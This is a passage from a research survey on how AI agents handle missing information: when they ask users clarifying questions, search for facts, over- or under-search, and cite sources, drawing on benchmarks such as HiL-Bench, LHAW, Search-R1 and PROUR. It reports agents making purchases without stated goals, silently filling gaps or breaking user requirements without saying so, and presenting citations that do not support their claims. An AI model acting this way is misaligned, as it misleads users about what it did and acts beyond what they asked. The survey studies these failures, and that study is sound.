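| Qwen 3 Coder | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

For most models, stronger encouragement changed how often they asked without making them much better at choosing when to ask. Llama 3.1 70B went from asking about half the reports to asking about nearly all of them, whether or not they were complete. DeepSeek-v2 asked less when the prompt encouraged it more, and Qwen 3 Coder never asked. Only Claude Sonnet 4 reduced both kinds of error, and it distinguished complete from incomplete reports 89% of the time. The test counted only questions in the first three turns, so it would miss questions from an agent that found a gap later, as agents have to in HiL-Bench.

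Vijayvargiya and colleagues then required the agents to ask questions, to measure how much asking helped. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of the success rate it had with full reports, while DeepSeek-v2 reached 59% and Llama 3.1 70B 54%. Without the requirement, the same agents missed most of this benefit.

The models also asked different kinds of questions. The Claude Sonnet models explored the code first and then asked for information it didn't contain, such as the behaviour the user expected. Qwen 3 Coder asked questions straight away, some about details it could have found in the code. It needed about six questions per report to get roughly as much new information as Claude Sonnet 4 did with four. DeepSeek-v2 asked about implementation details that a real user often wouldn't know.

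A useful answer from the user doesn't guarantee that the assistant will solve the task. Claude Sonnet 3.5 and the smaller Claude Haiku 3.5 extracted almost the same amount of information, but Sonnet solved 39.6% of the tasks and Haiku 26.8%. Part of that gap must come from differences in general coding ability. The evidence of unused answers is clearer for Qwen 3 Coder, which often searched the code for the files that needed changing even after the user had named them. It solved slightly fewer tasks when the user had named the files than when it had not asked.

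If one agent struggles to write code and watch for gaps at the same time, a developer can give the two jobs to different agents. Edwards and Schuster (2026) did this in *Ask or Assume*, and their system solved 69.4% of incomplete tasks, compared with 61.2% for a single agent that did both jobs. The decision to ask still depends on a model's judgment, however. *CONTRA* (2026), which describes a competing method, found that Ask or Assume often missed necessary questions.

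*CONTRA* collects a wide range of candidate questions and keeps those whose answers would change how the program behaves. This is close to choosing questions by their value of information. With a limit of five questions, it balanced precision and recall better than Ask or Assume and two other methods for all four coding agents tested, including ones built on GPT-5.5, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Even these newer models gained from outside help with their questions, which suggests that better coding ability has not made such help unnecessary.

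*QuestBench* (2025) tests only whether a model can choose the right question. Each problem lacks exactly one fact, and the model picks the question that would supply it, without having to decide whether to ask or do any work afterwards. OpenAI's o1-preview chose correctly in 91% of school mathematics problems, but in only 50% of logic problems and 42% of planning problems. Claude 3.5 Sonnet also scored 91% in mathematics, but only 8% in planning. Instructing it to reason step by step raised its planning score to 34% but lowered its score on problems written as equations from 95% to 74%.

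The researchers concluded that a model may be able to solve a complete problem but not identify which fact is missing from an incomplete version. This makes sense, because a model can solve the complete version by following one line of reasoning, but to find the missing fact it has to compare several and see where they all get stuck. The models tested date from 2024 and early 2025, so the scores are old, but the distinction still matters when someone infers from a coding or mathematics score that a model will know what to ask.

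### Over-asking and under-asking

An agent can also ask too many questions, which is hard to observe in a benchmark where every task has serious gaps. The long tasks in *LHAW* include gaps that turn out not to matter. A language model identifies the separate pieces of information in a task, estimates how important and how guessable each one is, and removes one or two. Other agents then attempt the shortened task several times. *LHAW* classifies the gap as outcome-critical if they always fail, divergent if their results vary, and benign if they reliably succeed. The published set contains 285 such tasks, covering tool use, office work in a simulated company and software repair.

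| Model | Tool use: runs with a question | Tool use: solved without and with asking | Software: runs with a question | Software: solved without and with asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 97% | 42%, 74% | 81% | 69%, 91% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% | 39%, 71% | 11% | 79%, 79% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50% | 44%, 65% | 0% | 73%, 72% |

On the tool-use tasks, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both gained 32 points when they could ask questions, but Claude gained more than twice as much per question. On the software tasks, GPT-5.2's frequent questions raised its score to 91%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash seldom asked and gained nothing. An agent that asks few questions may be selective or may have missed the gaps, so the number of questions has to be read together with the results.

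A language model judge flagged over-asking in 38% of the GPT-5.2 runs that contained a question, compared with 8% for Gemini 3 Flash. It flagged under-asking in 31% of Gemini 3 Flash's runs and 21% of GPT-5.2's. *LHAW* reports that models that didn't over-ask were much more likely to under-ask. The most common fault was a poorly constructed question, usually one that combined several questions.

These results differ from those of HiL-Bench, where the GPT models asked too little and Gemini asked too much about the databases. For GPT, the number of gaps may explain much of the difference. GPT-5.2 asked 1.7 questions per run in LHAW (counting only runs with at least one), where one or two details were missing, and GPT-5.4-Pro asked 1.7 per database task in HiL-Bench, where about four were missing, so the same habit looks excessive in LHAW and inadequate in HiL-Bench. Gemini's behaviour did change,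 with about one question per run in LHAW and 6.6 per database task in HiL-Bench, although the model versions also differed. Elfeki and colleagues interpret the failure patterns as fixed properties of each model family, but the comparison with LHAW suggests that the task and the surrounding software matter too. A developer should therefore test a model on the intended work before choosing it for its reputation for asking questions.

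The type of gap also affects how often guessing fails. On the tool-use tasks in *LHAW*, agents that couldn't ask solved 75–92% of the tasks that lacked background context, but only 31–37% of those that lacked a constraint. Replacing a detail with a vague phrase could also do more harm than deleting it. A mention of "the file" sometimes led agents to confidently assume which file was meant, while a complete omission made the gap easier to notice.

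Claude Sonnet 4.5 responded sensibly to what the prompt said about the user's time, asking 266 questions in 300 runs when the user was waiting to answer and 124 when the user was a busy executive. The benefit of asking, measured as progress through the steps of the task, fell from 25.6 to 16.7 points. The model also targeted its questions better than chance, asking about once per run when the gap was outcome-critical and the user was waiting, but only 0.22 times when the gap was benign and the user was busy. A developer can therefore use the prompt to adjust how often this model asks, but asking less leaves more work unfinished, and a prompt can't supply a correct estimate of what the user's time is worth.

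### Acting when the task itself is missing

In *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) stopped agents in the middle of simulated household, science and shopping tasks and replaced the whole task description with "xxxx". The agents could still see their previous actions, the current situation and the list of possible next steps. The instructions explicitly allowed them to ask the user a question. Five models answered ten times in each of 400 such situations.

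GPT-5.6-Sol took an ordinary action in 81% of the household responses, 37% of the science responses and 95% of the shopping responses. The other models did so most of the time, except DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash in the science tasks. In household situations where the recent steps suggested an obvious next one, such as opening a cupboard after carrying an object to it, GPT-5.6-Sol acted 99.7% of the time, compared with 28.9% when it still had to choose an object or a destination.

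Some of these actions are harmless, since looking around a room may help with almost any task, but purchases are harder to excuse. In the shop, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash took 960 ordinary actions, and for 920 of them it wrote in its reasoning that the user's requirements were missing. A second model judged that all 920 actions depended on those requirements. In another run, Qwen3.5-Plus noted that it had no stated goal, reasoned that it must have selected grey curtains earlier for a reason, and bought them, treating its own earlier guess as evidence of what the user wanted.

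Real users don't write "xxxx", so the percentages are weak evidence of how often agents act without a goal in practice. The test still helps show whether agents notice gaps, because this one is so obvious. An agent that continues here may be doing so because it is already working on the task, and it would have even less reason to stop when an otherwise normal request is missing a detail.

Liu and colleagues propose that training contributes to the problem. Models often learn to act as agents by imitating recorded runs, in which the previous steps frequently predict the next one. A model can therefore imitate a run well while making little use of the task description. As the researchers trained seven models this way, the models generally placed less weight on the task description and more on the current situation. When the researchers swapped in a different task, versions from later in training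 were often more likely to repeat the recorded action, even though it was now wrong. One model correctly restated that two phones belonged in the safe and then put a phone in the drawer.

Attention weights are only an indirect sign of what a model uses, so the swapped tasks are stronger evidence. Liu and colleagues also tried to fix the problem with a training penalty, which applies when changing the task has too little effect on the probability the model assigns to the recorded response. With the penalty, Qwen3-8B's average success on unfamiliar kinds of tasks rose from 42.5% to 47.6%. Those tasks had complete descriptions, so the result doesn't show that the penalty would make a model ask when the description is missing.

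### Asking now for a later task

An assistant that serves the same person for months may need to know things that the current request doesn't require. *Ask Now, Use Later* (Wu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who avoids crowded or loud events but never mentions it. The assistant helps with several events without asking about the user's preferences, and later accepts an invitation to a crowded one while the user is offline.

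One benchmark has 20 simulated users with 284 hidden preferences. An agent first works through ordinary tasks with the user and may ask any questions. It then faces tasks that depend on the hidden preferences, but can no longer ask. Each of these later tasks leads an agent that doesn't know the preferences towards the wrong action, so an agent can't do well just by being generally helpful.

Eight models passed 15–24% of the later tasks by default and 83–97% when the researchers gave them the relevant preference, so they could apply the preferences but hadn't obtained them. The researchers also tried a prompt that explained the value of asking about preferences and an instruction to ask one question in every session. The better of the two closed only 1–16% of the gap between these pass rates, depending on the model. Seven of the eight models followed the instruction to ask, but only 6–10%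 of their questions touched on a preference that mattered later.

The low hit rate results partly from the experiment's design. People have many preferences, and a question about one that isn't on the researchers' list counts as a miss even if it would have been useful in practice. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the scores reflect each model's assumptions about which preferences are worth asking about. The experiment does show that simply having assistants ask more is a poor solution, since most users would lose patience long before the tenth question. Assistants could also collect personal information they never need.

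### Planted gaps and everyday requests

Almost all of these tests use gaps that researchers planted. Each gap therefore has a known answer, but the tests don't show how common such gaps are in ordinary requests. Every HiL-Bench task has at least three or so, and an assistant that performed badly there might rarely encounter a comparable request at work. Planted gaps can also differ from natural ones. When Vijayvargiya and colleagues compared their shortened bug reports with real incomplete ones, the real ones contained more error messages, code and other technical clues. Real gaps may therefore be less damaging, because the agent has more to work from, but they may also be harder to notice.

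The simulated users in these tests answer immediately and give what the scoring program expects, so a model's measured gain from asking is closer to an upper limit than to a forecast of its gain with real users. Models also change quickly. Ambig-SWE covers models from 2024 and 2025, and LHAW and HiL-Bench tested versions that their makers have since replaced. GPT-5.6-Sol, a next-generation model, still acted despite a gap in the "xxxx" test, but the benchmarks differ too much to show a trend.

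AgentHabit, a benchmark by Song and colleagues, is closer to ordinary use and includes more recent models. It records what 18 models, including GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash, do in 86 everyday tasks that have no single correct approach, such as planning a trip. For example, if a parent asks how to restrict the time a child spends on a tablet, Claude wants to know which device it is, whereas GPT explains the steps for several kinds. Covering every likely case is a reasonable alternative to asking when there are few cases and the user can easily pick the right one.

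The families also differed in what they told the user. Except for their smaller versions, GPT and Claude models tended to state their assumptions, while Qwen and Google's models often filled gaps without asking or saying so. When the user's requirements conflicted, GPT and Claude models generally explained the conflict and offered an alternative. Google's models in particular more often broke or changed a requirement without making that clear. A language model classified the responses, and it matched the majority view of human judges in 84% of the cases where there was a majority. That is accurate enough to support conclusions about large differences between families, but not about small differences between individual models.

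These habits were stable enough that profiles built from one set of tasks still identified the same models on another, and a model trained on another model's recorded runs kept much of its own profile. Family membership was a less reliable guide for Claude, whose large and small models behaved quite differently. Observing a model was more reliable than asking it how it usually behaves, because the models' own descriptions matched their most common behaviour on only about half of the 23 habits that Song and colleagues measured.

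## Experiments on assistants that search for data themselves

An assistant that looks up a missing fact does not have to ask the user for it, and most of the missing facts in the customer-service conversations that Li and colleagues analysed were of a kind an assistant can look up. But the assistant may fail to search, search for the wrong thing, or trust an unreliable page, and the user may not notice. Most of the experiments below use factual questions with short, known answers so that a program can score thousands of attempts.

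### From a search on every request to searches the model chooses

The original form of retrieval-augmented generation runs one automatic search for every request. The search is wasteful when the model can answer without it, and it often fails when finding the answer takes two steps. For example, if someone asks where a record's distributor is based, the first search can't include the distributor's name because the assistant hasn't looked it up yet.

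ReAct, which Yao and colleagues had described by 2023, handles two-step searches by prompting the model to alternate between reasoning and tool calls, so it can use the first result to write the second query. The method needs no extra training, but Jin, Zeng and colleagues point out in *Search-R1* (2025) that models that rely on prompting often struggle with kinds of tasks that were not in their training.

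*Active Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2023) introduced FLARE, which searches only when the model's confidence seems low. The model drafts its next sentence, and the software checks the probability the model gave to each token (a word or part of a word). If any of these probabilities is low, the software uses the draft as a search query, and the model rewrites the sentence with the results. Otherwise, the software keeps the draft. FLARE matched or beat the alternatives on four tasks that required long answers.

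Like Horvitz's office software, FLARE compares a probability with a threshold, so it depends on calibration. Suppose a model is writing a flight's departure time. FLARE will search if the model divides its probability among several times, but if the model gives 98% probability to a time from last year's timetable, FLARE won't search and the mistake will remain. FLARE may also search unnecessarily, because a token can have a low probability when there are several good ways to phrase the sentence.

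*Self-RAG* (2023) trained the model to make these judgements explicitly. The model writes its answer in segments and adds special tokens that record its decisions. One token records whether to retrieve, with the options yes, no, or continue with the passages it already has. A second records whether a passage is relevant, and a third records whether the passage supports the segment fully, partially or not at all. A fourth rates the usefulness of the whole response.

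*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) also describes corrective retrieval, or CRAG, in which a separate evaluator grades each document as correct, ambiguous or incorrect. If no document is correct, the system searches the web. If some are correct, it removes their irrelevant sentences before the model answers. In both methods, a model predicts the grades, so a misread passage can still receive the highest grade.

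### One question through a search loop

Newer search agents make all of these decisions in a single loop, and Search-R1 is a simple example. The model writes each query between two tags, and the software returns the top three passages. The loop ends when the model gives an answer or reaches a limit on the number of actions. If the model produces neither a query nor an answer, the software inserts a sentence prompting it to rethink.

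Jin and colleagues published the transcript for a question about where the distributor of "Revenge", a single by the rapper XXXTentacion, is based:

1. Plan: the model reasons that it first has to identify the distributor.
2. Search: it sends a query with the artist, the single's title and the words "distributed company".
3. Read: the passage describes a mixtape, also called *Revenge*, that Empire Distribution released in 2017. The model concludes that Empire distributed the single.
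4. Search again: it looks up Empire's location and finds that the headquarters are in San Francisco.
5. Stop: it judges that it has enough information and answers "San Francisco, California", which is correct.
6. Cite: Search-R1 omits this step, because its prompt requests only the answer. An assistant that cites its sources would link to the two pages.

Those links would reveal a weakness in the reasoning. The question was about a single, but the first passage was about a mixtape. The same company probably distributed both, but the passage doesn't confirm this. On Self-RAG's scale, the passage partially supports the claim at best.

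### Training models to search

Jin and colleagues trained small versions of Qwen2.5, a family of open models, by reinforcement learning. An answer earned one point if it exactly matched the stored answer and nothing otherwise. They excluded the retrieved passages from the training calculation so that the model learned to write queries and answers, not to reproduce Wikipedia. Without the exclusion, the 7-billion-parameter model's average score fell from 43.1% to 34.3%.

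The table gives that model's average scores on three sets of mostly single-step questions and four sets that need several steps:

| Method | Single-step questions | Multi-step questions | All seven sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 22.7% | 14.6% | 18.1% |
| Trained without search | 34.6% | 22.4% | 27.6% |
| One search per question | 44.2% | 20.0% | 30.4% |
| Search-R1 | 52.5% | 36.1% | 43.1% |

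Training on such questions raises a model's score even if it never looks anything up, so the model trained without search is a useful comparison. Search-R1 beat that model by 15.5 points. A single search per question also beat it on single-step questions but did worse on multi-step ones. Two methods that used prompting alone to make the model search repeatedly averaged about 21% and 24%, which is worse than a single automatic search. The benefit came from combining repeated searches with training. It was smaller for the 3-billion-parameter model, whose best version scored 33.6%, compared with 27.0% for a single search.

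The model searched more often as training went on, and the reward did not penalise searches. Answering "I don't know" earned zero, the same as a wrong answer, so a model that maximised this reward would always guess.

A reward that arrives only at the end has another drawback. Many training methods compare several attempts at the same question and reinforce the better ones. If every attempt fails, they all score zero and the model learns nothing. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Information Gain-based Policy Optimization*, therefore reward each search separately:

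reward for a search = log(probability of the correct answer after it) − log(probability before it)

The method uses the model's own probabilities, and for longer answers it averages their logarithms over the answer's tokens. Suppose the probability of a one-token answer rises from 5% to 20% after the first search, falls to 10% after an irrelevant page, and rises to 80% after a third search. With natural logarithms, the rewards are 1.39, −0.69 and 2.08. The model can therefore learn which searches helped, even if it gets the final answer wrong. The final answer gets a separate reward based on how many words it shares with the stored answer.

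Li and colleagues score clarifying questions in much the same way, by how much the reply raises the probability of the user's true goal. Both rewards depend on the right answer, not just on the model's certainty. If a misleading page makes a model sure of a wrong answer, the model's entropy falls, so a reward for lower entropy would be positive, while Wang and colleagues' reward would be negative.

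With live Google searches, their method averaged 60.2 out of 100 on the same seven question sets, compared with 51.9 for the same model rewarded only for its final answer. For a smaller model, the score rose from 32.3 to 48.9. These figures measure word overlap, so they aren't comparable with the exact-match percentages for Search-R1. Later work suggests the basic idea is sound. Xie et al. (2026), in *TIPS*, also reward individual turns and report exact-match scores 11.8% higher than those from PPO, a standard training algorithm. *Information Gain-based Rollout Policy Optimization* (2026) uses information gain to decide which partly finished searches to extend during training, and *Information-Gain Calibrated On-Policy Distillation for Deep Search Agents* (2026) applies a similar loop to questions with images.

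Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs a known correct answer, which limits its use for open-ended work. There is no known correct answer to how a department should be reorganised, for example, so the software can't calculate whether a search brought the model closer to one.

### The same questions with and without search

Search can make an assistant worse at recognising questions that have no answer. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (Xie, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on the same questions with and without a search tool. Half the questions had answers. The others asked about something unknown ("Who won the 2030 World Cup in football?"), rested on a false premise ("How many eggs do tigers lay?") or lacked context ("What is the capital of Georgia?", which could mean the country or the American state). The right response to these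 was to abstain, for example by explaining the problem or asking for clarification.

| Average over nine models | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|
| Answerable questions: correct | 55.5% | 68.8% |
| Unknown answer: abstained | 65.0% | 60.4% |
| False premise: abstained | 69.6% | 60.7% |
| Missing context: abstained | 27.7% | 22.0% |

Search raised all nine models' accuracy on answerable questions by at least 10 percentage points. The evidence that search harms abstention is weaker. Across all three types, average abstention fell from 54.7% to 47.7%, but more than half of that fall came from one small model, Hermes3-3B, which went from 60.8% to 27.5%. The average for the other eight fell from 52.7% to 50.2%. A language model graded the responses and agreed with human judges 84% of the time, so a difference of 2.5 points is hard to interpret.

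If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, search does better on average across the nine models unless about two-thirds or more of the questions are unanswerable. An assistant that acts on its answers may need to be more careful, because confusing the US state of Georgia with the country could lead it to book a flight to the wrong continent.

Even without search, the models answered nearly three-quarters of the questions that had missing context, so the search tool did not create the main problem. A search can't determine which Georgia the user means, but it can return good evidence about one of them, and the assistant can then give a well-sourced answer about the wrong one.

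### Searching too much and too little

Xie and colleagues define over-searching as continuing to search after further searches have stopped improving the results. They measure it by the cost of each correct response:

cost per correct response = total of (tokens written + 0.25 × tokens read + 500 × searches) ÷ number of correct responses

On average, search doubled the cost of a response from 382 to 765 tokens, weighted to approximate commercial prices. When the researchers raised the limit on searches for OpenAI's o4-mini from 0 to 19, the first search greatly improved accuracy. Accuracy peaked at around seven searches, but the cost kept rising and the model abstained less and less. Setting the same model to reason harder nearly tripled the cost and raised its accuracy on answerable questions from 74.1% to 74.6%. In a comparison with o4-mini and GPT-4o-mini, a deep research version of o4-mini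 was the most accurate, but each of its correct responses cost 221 times as much as one from GPT-4o-mini without search.

For most models, wrong answers to unanswerable questions used the most resources, perhaps because the models responded to failed searches by searching more. GPT-4o-mini was more likely to try to answer an unanswerable question when it followed several answerable ones in the same conversation.

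Simple instructions helped. When the prompt told six of the models that abstaining was acceptable, their average abstention rate rose from 50.2% to 60.2%, higher than without search. Accuracy on answerable questions fell by 1.5 points, and the cost fell by about a quarter. Xie and colleagues conclude that models still can't search rationally, but the result suggests that part of the problem is default behavior that developers can change.

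Under-searching is harder to measure, because a model that stops early looks efficient and sometimes guesses correctly. The o4-mini test gives some indication, since a model that always stopped after one search would miss the later gains. But the number of searches doesn't show whether a model looked for the right information. In one of Jin and colleagues' failed transcripts, the model had to name the award for which an expanded version of the magazine article "Is Google Making Us Stoopid?" was a finalist. It sent almost the same query three times and never searched for the title of the expanded work. It then answered "National Magazine Award", which appears in none of the published passages. The correct answer was the Pulitzer Prize.

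### Outdated and conflicting sources

Xie and colleagues tested the effect of outdated information by giving six models either a 2025 or a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. Accuracy on answerable questions was nearly the same, at 71.4% with the 2025 copy and 71.1% with the 2018 copy, probably because many of the questions come from older test sets about settled facts. The result does not show that an assistant can safely use old data for fares, laws or software documentation.

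Accuracy fell only to 70.1% with a noisy collection of web text that excluded Wikipedia, but the cost per correct response was 3.6 times as high. Live web search gave the best accuracy, 72.3%, and the lowest abstention rate, 46.5%. Xie and colleagues suggest that the web more often contains the answer to a real question, but also has more material that seems to answer an impossible one.

Their closest test of conflicting sources used the documents that the models had retrieved for each unanswerable question. A language model sorted these documents into misleading ones, which appeared to support an answer, and ones that indicated there was none.

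| Documents retrieved for an unanswerable question | Range of abstention rates across six models |
|---|---|
| Only misleading documents | 16–20% |
| At least as many misleading documents as warnings | 36–57% |
| More warnings than misleading documents | 72–84% |
| Only warnings | 89–99% |

The models seem to adopt the answer that most of the documents they find support. That is risky on the web, where ten sites may have copied the same mistake. It also makes the models less likely to recognize unanswerable questions, because people seldom publish pages explaining that something is unknown. Warnings made up only 13–22% of the documents the models retrieved for these questions.

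The documents may not account for all of the differences in the table, since a question that brings up only warnings may be easier to recognise as unanswerable. When Xie and colleagues added ten artificial warnings per question to the collection, the abstention rate rose by only 3.6 points. One likely reason is that the search engine ranked the new documents too low for the models to see many of them. The test also covers only disagreement about whether an answer exists. If two pages give different departure times for the same flight, a good assistant should work out which is current or tell the user that they differ, and the abstention rate doesn't measure this.

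### Not found, misused or falsely believed

An assistant that searches for data can give a wrong answer because it didn't find the right fact, found it but misused it, or believed a false source. An accuracy score counts all three as the same error, although they need different fixes.

| Failure | Example | What could help |
|---|---|---|
| The right fact was not found | The repeated searches about the magazine article | Different queries, other sources, or an admission that the search failed |
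| The right fact was found and misused | GPT-5.4 used a database column that its background documents stated did not exist | A comparison of each claim with the retrieved text |
| A false source was believed | A model reads a 2018 encyclopedia correctly and names the wrong host for "the last World Cup" | A check of the source's date, origin and agreement with others |

The GPT-5.4 example comes from Elfeki and colleagues' HiL-Bench, and the World Cup example is an illustration based on one of Xie and colleagues' questions. Developers can often tell from a saved transcript which kind of failure occurred. If the right fact is in the retrieved text, the model misused it. If the fact is missing and a retrieved page supports the wrong answer, the model relied on a false source. Otherwise, the search failed and the model supplied the missing fact itself.

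In some runs, the model fails to find the right fact and also misreads the passage it does find. Jin and colleagues give the example of a question about who won the second season of *The Rap Game*, a television contest. The search returned an accurate passage about Chandra Davis, who won a different show, *Flavor of Love 2*, but the model reported her as the winner of *The Rap Game*. Better search results would have helped, and so would a simple check that the passage was about the right programme.

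These remedies can interfere with each other. Extra searches make the assistant more likely to find the right fact, but they also bring in more pages that it could misread or wrongly believe. Some of those pages may contain hostile instructions. An assistant prone to misreading may therefore gain little from a higher search limit.

### Citations and the work of checking them

Unlike an answer from the model's memory, an answer with a citation lets the user check a claim by opening the page and looking for it. This would expose the mistake about *The Rap Game* almost immediately, because the linked page names a different show. It would help much less when the page itself is outdated or false, because the user would find the claim there and would need a second source to catch the error.

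Answer accuracy is a poor substitute for a citation test. Search-R1 and Wang and colleagues' method both reward the answer without checking whether the retrieved pages support it. In the "Revenge" example, the answer was right but its support was incomplete. In a run that Jin and colleagues also count as a success, the model determined which of two baseball executives was older. Its output presents Jed Hoyer's exact birth date as a search result, but the passage, as abridged in the published transcript, doesn't include the date, so a link to it would look like evidence without supporting the claim. The date may have come from the model's training instead.

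The same thing can happen with wrong answers. When asked who directed a film starring Steve Cochran and Ray Teal, the model wrote that it had "found out" that Sam Peckinpah directed one, and gave his name as the answer. The correct answer was Louis King, and the last published passage mentions neither actor. A user who saw only the model's answer and a link to a page about Peckinpah might well accept it.

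A proper test has to compare each claim with the page cited for it. It should measure both the share of citations that support their claims and the share of claims that have adequate support. An assistant could do well on the first measure by citing only its safest claims, leaving readers no way to check the rest. Self-RAG's support grades are a step towards automatic checking. But a model that misread a passage may repeat its mistake when it grades the result, so an independent grader and a sample checked by people would provide better evidence.

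Checking citations also takes time. Suppose a report has 40 cited claims and each takes two minutes to check. Checking them all would take 80 minutes, which could be as much time as the assistant saved. If four of the citations are bad, a user who checks ten at random has a 70% chance of finding at least one, but this takes 20 minutes and leaves 30 citations unchecked. It is often better to check the few claims that would change the user's decision. An assistant can make checking easier by quoting the relevant sentence next to each link, since finding a passage in a long document may take longer than reading the passage.

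### Fixed questions and open-ended work

Questions with stored answers let researchers compare methods easily, but they leave out much of the difficulty of real research. The question is complete, and the answer is usually a name, a place or a date. Some answers can be guessed. One of Jin and colleagues' examples asks which of two people was a pianist, so an assistant that knew nothing about either would be right half the time.

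Small error rates add up across the many claims in a report. If each of 40 claims independently has a 95% chance of being correct, the chance that all of them are correct is only 13%. Even if every claim is true, a report can mislead by omitting the strongest evidence against its conclusion. An exact-match score can't detect that omission. It also can't show whether an agent stopped searching at a sensible point, because finding any single fact doesn't settle an open-ended question. A deep research agent may also have to work out what a vague request means before choosing what to look for.

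Like planted gaps, the mix of questions is artificial. Xie and colleagues made half of their questions unanswerable and took them from existing test sets instead of real search logs, so their results don't show how often an assistant will encounter unanswerable ones.

Stored answers also go out of date. In Xie and colleagues' set, the stored answer to "Where was the last world cup held?" is Qatar, the host in 2022. After the 2026 tournament in North America, an assistant that searched and gave the current answer would score lower on this question than one that relied on old training data.

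## Experiments on choosing between the user and other sources

An assistant that notices it is missing information can still turn to the wrong source. It may ask the user for something its tools could supply, or search for something only the user knows.

Both errors occur in tests. Li and colleagues sorted 19,022 steps, of which 645 were questions that asked customers for details the assistant could have looked up, and 2,075 depended on what the customer wanted. *InteractComp* (Deng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 models on questions that no search could settle without help from the user. One of them, GLM-4.5, could both search and ask but asked in only 0.25% of its turns.

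### How PROUR separates the two kinds of gap

Li and colleagues built PROUR, a system that decides before each step whether the assistant should ask the user, look something up or act. A language model first independently generates five readings of the user's goal. For each reading, it suggests four possible next actions, such as a flight search or a change to a booking. It then scores every suggested action under every reading, which gives five probability distributions over the same list of actions. PROUR also averages these into a single distribution.

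The entropy of a distribution is H = −Σ p(a) log p(a), where p(a) is the probability of action a. PROUR splits the uncertainty about the next action into two parts:

user-side uncertainty = entropy of the averaged distribution − average entropy of the five distributions

world-side uncertainty = average entropy of the five distributions

User-side uncertainty is high when different readings lead to different actions, so it matters which one the user meant. World-side uncertainty is high when the assistant wouldn't know what to do even if it knew the user's goal. PROUR then applies a simple rule:

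1. If user-side uncertainty is above 0.25, ask the user.
2. Otherwise, if world-side uncertainty is above 0.20, look something up.
3. Otherwise, act.

Suppose "move my flight to a later one" has only two readings. The assistant is certain to search tonight's flights if the traveller means this evening, and tomorrow's if the traveller means tomorrow. Each reading's distribution over searches has an entropy of 0, but their average gives each search a probability of 50%, which is 1 bit of entropy. The user-side uncertainty is therefore 1 − 0 = 1 bit and the world-side uncertainty is 0, so PROUR asks the user.

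Now suppose the two readings differ only in why the traveller wants the 21:40 flight, and the assistant doesn't know whether the ticket allows changes. Under both readings, it assigns a 50% probability to making the change and 50% to explaining that it can't. Each distribution has 1 bit of entropy, and so does their average. The user-side uncertainty is 1 − 1 = 0 and the world-side uncertainty is 1 bit, so PROUR looks up the fare rules. The total uncertainty is the same in both examples, so the assistant could not use a single confidence score to decide whether to ask the user or look up the answer.

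The split between uncertainty about the user and uncertainty about the world depends on the readings the model generates. If all five take "later" to mean this evening, the user-side uncertainty is zero and PROUR won't ask, even if the traveller meant tomorrow. If two evening flights look equally good, PROUR will treat the remaining uncertainty as being about the world and query the database, although only the traveller can say which flight they prefer.

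On 240 steps from airline conversations, PROUR's choices of source had an average F1 score of 74%, compared with 54% for the same model when prompted to choose a source. However, the instructions for labelling the correct choices were flawed because they counted a customer's email address or order number as world-side information even when the assistant had to ask for it, such as when it didn't yet know who the customer was. The score therefore measures how well PROUR separates facts from preferences, which is slightly different from separating what the tools can look up from what the user knows.

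### Results in simulated customer service

In τ-bench, an assistant receives a company's rules and a set of tools for reading and changing its records, then serves a simulated customer. Each task counts as a success or a failure. Li and colleagues tested PROUR on 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. They had trained its question writer on other retail tasks, using a reward for information gain, but not on any airline tasks.

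| Method | Retail | Airline | Average | Steps per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base agent | 16.80% | 18.00% | 17.40% | 28.9 |
| Ask-before-Plan, the best earlier method | 23.19% | 24.00% | 23.60% | 23.5 |
| PROUR, questions to the user only | 24.30% | 26.00% | 25.15% | 23.2 |
| PROUR, lookups only | 15.70% | 30.00% | 22.85% | 30.7 |
| PROUR, source chosen by a prompted model | 23.50% | 28.00% | 25.75% | 23.4 |
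| PROUR | 27.00% | 29.33% | 28.17% | 21.3 |

PROUR had the highest average and used the fewest steps, but it still failed more than 70% of the tasks. The models in this test were small. An 8-billion-parameter model served as the agent, the customer and the fact-checker, and a 1.7-billion-parameter model wrote the questions. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the agent, PROUR raised success from 37.12% to 48.20%, so the method can also help a stronger agent.

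The choice of source accounts for a fairly small part of the improvement. PROUR beat the version with a prompted choice by 2.4 points on average, or four or five of the 165 tasks. The quality of the questions mattered more. When Li and colleagues kept PROUR's routing but used an untrained question writer, the success rate fell to 22.51%, below that of the version that could only question the user. On τ³-bench, a newer version of the test, PROUR again had the best average, at 29.00%, but the version with a prompted choice did better on airline tasks, scoring 36% to PROUR's 30%.

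The version that only asked users improved on the base agent by more than the version that only looked things up, although 89.1% of the steps in Li and colleagues' count were world-side. One likely reason is that the base agent already used its tools to look up orders and flights, so it could fill many world-side gaps without help, while a missed preference can make an otherwise correct task fail. The number of gaps of each kind is therefore a poor guide to which kind causes most failures.

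The 89.1% figure also includes steps that most people wouldn't call missing information. Of these steps, 5,388, or 28% of the total, concerned whether the assistant had made a mistake in its own work, such as a wrong sum, a swapped departure and destination, or a replacement flight booked without cancelling the original. Without them, the user-side share rises from 10.9% to about 15%, a figure that applies only to customer service.

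### Incomplete queries and deep research agents

A deep research agent can misunderstand the question and write a complete report without discovering the mistake, whereas a customer service assistant finds out fairly quickly that it lacks an order number. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* used a test called UNDERSPEC-DR to measure how much such misunderstandings harm the report.

To find out what people leave out of their queries, the researchers had three junior colleagues in engineering, computing and construction use DR Tulu, an open deep research agent, for their own work over two weeks. When a report missed what they wanted, the colleagues rewrote the query and ran it again. This produced 203 pairs of first and final queries, and in 176 of them the final query added information. Of those 176 first queries, 45% lacked scope, such as a period, place or population; 37% lacked a precise technical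 term; and 33% lacked a preference about the answer. All the pairs came from questions the agent had first failed to answer satisfactorily, so they don't show how often ordinary queries are incomplete.

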